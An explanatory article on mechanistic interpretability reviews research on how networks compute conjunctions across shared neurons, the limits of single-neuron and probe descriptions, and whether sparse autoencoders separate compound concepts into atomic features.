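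With 16 neurons for eight ANDs, each AND could have had its own neuron. Sharing therefore doesn't require a shortage of neurons, as Lecomte et al. also found in their toy model. Adler and colleagues suggest that many more solutions use overlapping sets of neurons than separate ones, so training is more likely to end up in a solution with overlap.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the full Universal AND problem. The networks usually had 100 inputs, with three on at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs. They learned a different solution from the one Hänni and colleagues constructed. Every neuron has a substantial weight on every input, and its weights take only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, one for each combination of weights. The table shows each group's output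 with a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off.

| Inputs on | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative | 4 × (first column + last column − middle two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last column computes AND, though none of the four groups does so alone. A different combination of the same groups would give OR or XOR. Other inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. Newgas found that training doesn't produce one neuron per AND even when there are enough neurons. The distributed solution depends on sparse inputs, and when ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, the networks began to use cruder methods.

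These experiments used artificial inputs that are independent of each other. But in real scenes, beds and pillows appear together far more often than they would by chance. A real network might therefore benefit from having a neuron for a common pair, even if a toy network does better by spreading the pair over many neurons.

### What would a single neuron look like?

Each of these arrangements makes a different prediction about what a search for formulas would find.

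| How the layer computes ANDs | What makes one neuron fire | Best formula |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per pair | one particular pair | A AND B, with a good match |
| Random subsets | any two features from its subset | a long list of pairs, each a weak match |
| Output channels | the pairs it serves, and accidental pairs among their members | several pairs joined by OR |
| Dense weights | many different mixtures | no short formula fits |

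In the second and third rows, the neuron should look polysemantic, and there can be many accidental pairs. For example, neuron 4 in the network of Adler and colleagues serves four pairs with eight different inputs. Those inputs can form 28 pairs, so up to 24 of the pairs that activate it could be accidental.

Mu and Andreas's search would have trouble describing such a neuron, because it cannot build (A AND B) OR (C AND D). It also uses only the top half percent of activations. A neuron with a random subset of features responds more strongly when more of them are on, so those activations would come disproportionately from images in which three or four of the features occur together.

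ResNet-18's IoU scores are low, as we would expect if its units were parts of larger codes, but this is weak evidence because inaccurate outlines and missing labels also lower the scores. Mu and Andreas inspected the units by hand and judged most of their concept combinations to be meaningful. If the concepts were grouped at random, most combinations should contain unrelated concepts. Units in that layer may belong to distributed codes, but their concepts don't seem to be grouped at random.

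Unit 314 is consistent with either view. If its inputs were visual features such as stone walls, tiles and lamps, it could fire for different pairs of them in castles, bathrooms and operating rooms, and its formula would list the places where those pairs occur. The theory allows this but doesn't make it more likely than a single shared pattern.

### Why study single neurons?

Describing neurons one at a time can still be useful even if concepts are often spread over many of them. A neuron is a part of the network that researchers don't have to choose or train, and recording it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. ReLU also acts on each neuron's value separately, which makes the neuron a unit of the computation.

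A probe's result depends on the researcher's choices. The binding information that Huang and colleagues recovered from the same summary token ranged from 14 to 49 percent, depending on the probe. A successful probe may also find something that the network never uses. Olah gives the example of a layer with one neuron for every coloured shape. A linear probe for "red" would work perfectly by adding up the red-circle neuron, the red-square neuron and so on, although the layer has no feature for red. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear probe can read the AND of any two inputs from a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights, as long as few inputs are on. Finding "red AND cube" with a probe therefore does not prove that the network learned the combination.

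When a concept is spread over many neurons, a catalogue of individual neurons can miss it completely. In the network of Adler and colleagues, the AND of inputs 3 and 11 is essential to the answer, but no neuron responds to that pair alone. Someone who described all 16 neurons correctly could still fail to notice this AND.

Fong and Vedaldi warn that looking at the strongest responses of single units favours the cases that are easiest to interpret. They also cite earlier work in which the images that most strongly activated random combinations of a layer's units looked as coherent as those for individual units. A coherent set of top images for a neuron therefore doesn't show that the neuron is the right unit of description.

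Weights can sometimes reveal a distributed concept without a trained probe. Adler and colleagues compared the inputs' weights in small networks trained on pairs, ignoring the weights' signs, and matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar. This recovered nearly every pair when the network had enough training data to learn its task well. The method relies on each input belonging to exactly one pair. Concepts in photographs, such as water and blue, don't meet that condition.

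## Do sparse autoencoders separate compound concepts into their parts?

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate the features that share a layer's neurons. It rewrites the layer's activations as a sum of a few latents, chosen from a set that is usually much larger than the number of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* argues that if superposition makes neurons polysemantic, a method that finds the features' directions could replace those neurons with single-concept latents.

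### Training with two competing costs

The encoder computes each latent's activation from the layer's activations, just as an ordinary ReLU neuron would. The decoder has a direction for each latent, a list with one number per neuron. It multiplies each direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results to reconstruct the layer. Training then minimises

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the latents' activations)

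The second term, weighted by λ, is the L1 penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any one input. Training also keeps every direction at length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny activations and long directions.

The penalty also weakens the latents that remain active. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a single feature of strength 1 with λ = 1. The loss is (1 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = 0.5, so the autoencoder reconstructs the feature at half its strength. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations, either k for each input (TopK) or an average of k per input across a batch (BatchTopK).

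The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder does not refer to concepts. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that only the reconstruction term is directly connected to the original network's behaviour. Sparsity is a proxy for interpretability, and sparse features can still be hard to interpret.

### Why "red triangle" can cost less than "red" and "triangle"

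Suppose a layer represents red and triangle as perpendicular directions of length 1. A red triangle is then the sum of the two, which has length √2, or about 1.41. If the autoencoder uses separate latents for red and triangle, each has an activation of 1, and the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing along the sum reconstructs the red triangle just as well with an activation of 1.41, which lowers the penalty by 0.59λ each time a red triangle appears.

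If the number of latents were unlimited, an autoencoder would therefore do best with one for every common combination. With three colours and three shapes, that means nine latents instead of six. But the number is limited, and an extra latent could instead represent a feature that doesn't have one yet. The table compares the two uses for λ = 0.1, allowing for the weakened activations.

| Use of one extra latent | Loss without it | Loss with it | Saving per occurrence |
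|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle, when red and triangle already have latents | 0.195 | 0.139 | 0.056 |
| A new perpendicular feature of length one | 1.000 | 0.098 | 0.903 |

The compound latent is better only if red triangles occur more than 16 times as often as the missing feature. With a stronger penalty (λ = 0.5), they need to occur only 2.4 times as often. A strong penalty thus favours common combinations over rare single features. Demian Till's 2024 post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* warned about this.

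Replacing the penalty with a fixed number of active latents doesn't remove the incentive to mix features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this for an autoencoder with two latents, only one of which can fire at a time, and two perpendicular features that sometimes occur together. The solution with the lowest error always mixes the features. For example, if the "red" latent tilts 10 degrees towards "triangle", the squared error on red alone rises from 0 to 0.03, but the error on a red triangle falls from 1 to 0.66.

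Toy experiments in 2024 gave the argument some support. A small network stored four features in two hidden neurons, and every input combined one of the first two features with one of the last two. Autoencoders trained on the hidden neurons mostly learned the pairs. This may not be a mistake, because data made up entirely of pairs doesn't show that the pairs have parts. A second version, in which three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, is better evidence. The autoencoders found single features more often in that version, but not reliably.

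A similar saving in active latents can produce latents of the form A AND NOT B. If a latent for "st" at the start of a word also includes the "s" direction, a general "s" latent doesn't need to fire on those words. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) calls this feature absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an "s" latent that missed 682 tokens (words or word fragments) starting with s. On 306 of these, a latent for "st" fired instead. A search over formulas might describe the general latent as s AND NOT st, although the exclusion would come from the autoencoder, not the language model.

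### Breaking latents down with a second autoencoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents have parts. They trained a "meta" autoencoder on the decoder directions of another autoencoder instead of on a network's activations. The original autoencoder had 49,152 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small. The meta-autoencoder was trained to reconstruct each latent's decoder direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

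Many of the resulting parts make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so one informative part would often have been enough to identify the right one.

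The meta-latents explain only 55 percent of the variation in the latents' directions. The parts of a latent's direction also don't determine when it fires. For example, an Einstein latent shouldn't fire on Max Planck's name, even though Planck was also a famous German scientist. The network may well have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction overlaps with those of related features.

Comparing autoencoders of different sizes gives stronger evidence for composition. Researchers already knew that a broad latent in a small autoencoder can split into narrower latents in a larger autoencoder. Leask and colleagues also found latents in larger autoencoders that closely resembled several latents of a smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". The meta-latents were similar to the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of about the same size, so a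 small autoencoder seems to learn many of the parts directly.

Making an autoencoder smaller may avoid some compound latents, but it also leaves out features. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in an autoencoder half its size. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstructions, so the larger one had captured information that the smaller one missed.

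### Penalising latents that break down easily

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains both autoencoders together so that the main one learns fewer decomposable latents. Training alternates between them. The meta-autoencoder learns to reconstruct the main one's directions, and the main one pays a penalty for each latent of

exp(−squared error of the meta-reconstruction / σ²)

The penalty is 1 when the meta-autoencoder reconstructs a direction perfectly and approaches 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by the constant σ². In the colour and shape example, six meta-latents could reconstruct all nine compound directions, using two for each, so each compound would have a penalty of 1.

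Levinson compared the method with ordinary training on one layer of GPT-2 Large, using 20,480 latents, of which 64 were active on average. The description score measures how well another model, given a description of a latent, can tell real examples from altered ones. Guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength of correlation between two latents' firing | 0.00227 | 0.00210 (7.5% lower) |
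| Description score | 0.230 | 0.248 (7.6% higher) |
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.097 | 9.3% higher |
| Increase in GPT-2's prediction loss when it runs on the reconstruction | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The gains are small. Only 51.6 percent of latents had a better description score than their closest match from ordinary training. The reduction in correlation may be smaller than it looks, because four other ordinary autoencoders averaged 0.00215. If Levinson measured those autoencoders in the same way, the correlation with the penalty is only about 2 percent below their average. Tripling the penalty's weight raised the reconstruction error by 13 to 20 percent and made the correlations stronger.

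Correlation between latents is also a doubtful measure of whether compound concepts have been separated into their parts. If three colours and three shapes form nine equally common combinations, latents for those combinations never fire together, and the average strength of correlation between them is 0.125. Separate latents for the colours and shapes average 0.2, because two colours or two shapes have a stronger negative correlation than two of the nine combinations. If lower correlation counts as better separation, the compound latents would look better.

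Levinson's examples are easier to interpret. Ordinary training produced one latent for the word "too", while the new method produced one for "too hot" and another for "me too". The combined latent had a description score of 0.73 and the separate ones scored 0.68 and 0.17, so neither was easier to describe than the original. Tests on the larger model Gemma 2 9B were less conclusive because training had not fully converged and only one setting clearly improved the description score.

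### What two latents have in common

An autoencoder may represent a compound concept with two latents that fire together instead of a single latent. Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases in 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. They chose 120 pairs of latents that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance, then asked a language model to write a rule for the tokens on which both fired. Combining two latents in this way is the same AND operation that Mu and Andreas use in their formulas, applied to tokens instead of pixels.

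Zhang and colleagues counted the rule as a good fit if its F1 score was at least 0.7, which it was for 37 of the 120 pairs. The F1 score is high only if the rule accepts most of the right tokens and few of the wrong ones. They then used a language model to judge how each intersection related to its two latents.

| Kind of intersection | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True conjunction, the evident common meaning of the two latents | 14 | names from the ancient world, and words for "outdated": *ancient, fossil, antiquity* |
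| Only part of what the two latents share | 16 | – |
| New concept, with nothing in common between the two latents | 7 | forms of "add", and verbs of sorting: *add, insert, attach, remove, delete* |

Almost none of the 120 intersections matched an existing latent, so a catalogue of single latents would miss these concepts. But the counts for the three kinds are uncertain. The language model classified 38 percent of the well-described intersections and 37 percent of the others as capturing what their latents share, so its classifications were unrelated to how well a rule fitted. The "new" example is also debatable, since adding and sorting are both things people do to lists.

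The rule-writing model did much worse on tokens where one latent fired and the other didn't, and its rules for these AND NOT regions performed no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tokens where both latents fire are usually the most typical examples of each, and that the remaining tokens are a mixture of marginal cases.

Tokens that start with a given letter and follow a space form a compound concept whose parts are known in advance. In four of five autoencoders, the intersection of a letter latent and a space latent matched these tokens with an average F1 of 0.53 to 0.71, while the best single latent reached only 0.31 to 0.47. The autoencoders had mostly represented the two properties separately, even though a compound latent would have required fewer active latents.

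### Does a yellow shovel keep its shovel latents?

If latents stand for separate parts, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should switch on some latents for yellow and leave those for shovel active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding up to five compatible adjectives to each of 200 nouns. They recorded which latents were active at the noun in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel."

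Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20 and 60 percent of the noun's latents, and the share rose with each adjective. Autoencoders don't always do this. In toy data made from 70 known features, the latents active for a pair of features were close to the combined set active for each feature alone, as long as the autoencoder had enough latents.

A compound "yellow shovel" latent that replaces "shovel" would explain some of the losses, but probably not most. Bolik and colleagues found similar patterns in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train small groups of latents to reconstruct the input by themselves so that general latents stay general. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, this design greatly reduces absorption and compound latents but doesn't eliminate them.

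The language model itself may cause much of the change. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, usually at the noun. Most of these had faded to near zero by the layer where they disappeared, with no sign of active suppression. The model may have already used the information, or stored it differently once the adjective was there. Either way, one can't read a compound concept from a layer just by adding up the latents for its parts.

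### Do atomic features exist?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, define atomic features in a way that doesn't depend on whether people find them simple. They assume that a model builds every representation by adding up at most K features from a fixed list of M, each with its own direction and a variable strength. The features on this list are the atomic ones. They also assume that no small group of directions nearly cancels out, so only one combination of a few features can produce each representation.

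They prove that the list is unique if the inputs cover all combinations of K features with enough variety in their strengths. No other list that meets the same conditions can describe every input exactly with fewer than K features at a time. A list with fewer than M features would need at least 2K features to describe some inputs.

This seems to contradict the red triangle calculation, where compound latents describe each object with one latent instead of two, because the theorem assumes more varied inputs. A single diagonal latent can't reproduce a triangle that is only faintly red, or a patch of red with no shape. Peng and colleagues use the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk. The word "sidewalktree" saves effort until the person sees a tree alone and has to add a word meaning "no sidewalk". So the theorem favours separate features when they vary separately, but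 some pairs may not vary enough in real inputs.

The theory predicts that larger autoencoders keep the common atomic features that smaller ones find, if the number of active latents is suitable. Peng and colleagues tested this using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-latent autoencoders had a match in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data.

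These results show more stability than Leask and colleagues' work suggests, but a stable direction may still represent a compound concept. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. An equal mixture of red and triangle has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with red alone, so "red triangle" could count as a match for "red". Comparing when latents fire is a stricter test here, and on that test 60 to 66 percent of the latents still had a match in every larger autoencoder.

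Peng and colleagues call mixed latents "molecules" and expect them to separate as autoencoders grow. One latent in a 4,096-latent autoencoder responds to data transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest autoencoder has separate latents for these. The pattern is more complicated for words starting with "a", nearly all of which share one latent in the smallest autoencoder. At 2,048 latents, the general latent misses most words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as", which have their own latents. At 131,072, the general latent covers them again, alongside the specific ones. The general latent no longer misses these words when the smaller autoencoders are allowed as many active latents as the largest, so the sparsity setting caused the gap.

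However, allowing more latents to be active isn't always better. In one of the autoencoders that Zhang and colleagues studied, specific latents often replaced the general letter latent when 40 could be active. At 160, the general latent usually fired as well. At 640, the latent for one letter fired on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters. The same layer can therefore appear to contain exclusions, a neat hierarchy or polysemantic units, depending on how many latents can be active. EleutherAI reports that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can also learn different latents, although earlier work found designs with an L1 penalty to be fairly stable.

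Together, these results make it likely that better settings will eliminate some compound latents, and they give moderate support for a shared core of common features. They don't show that this core is indivisible, because Peng and colleagues use the latents of their largest autoencoder as stand-ins for atoms, and a larger autoencoder might split those latents again. Their tests also compare autoencoders with one another, which can't show whether a model computes with the features the autoencoders find. Nor do the features necessarily match human categories. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only 5 percent of the latents chosen to represent a letter closely matched it. One latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it represented "b near the start".

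Leask and colleagues conclude, more practically, that researchers should try several sizes of autoencoder and choose the one that suits the task. A single Einstein latent is better than six general ones for finding mentions of Einstein, but it could be a poor choice for changing a model's behaviour, because amplifying it might also push the model towards Germany or astronomy. Choosing a size by task works whether or not atomic features exist, so it is the safer approach for now. Atomic features could still give the best account of how a network computes, even if compound latents are more convenient for particular tasks.
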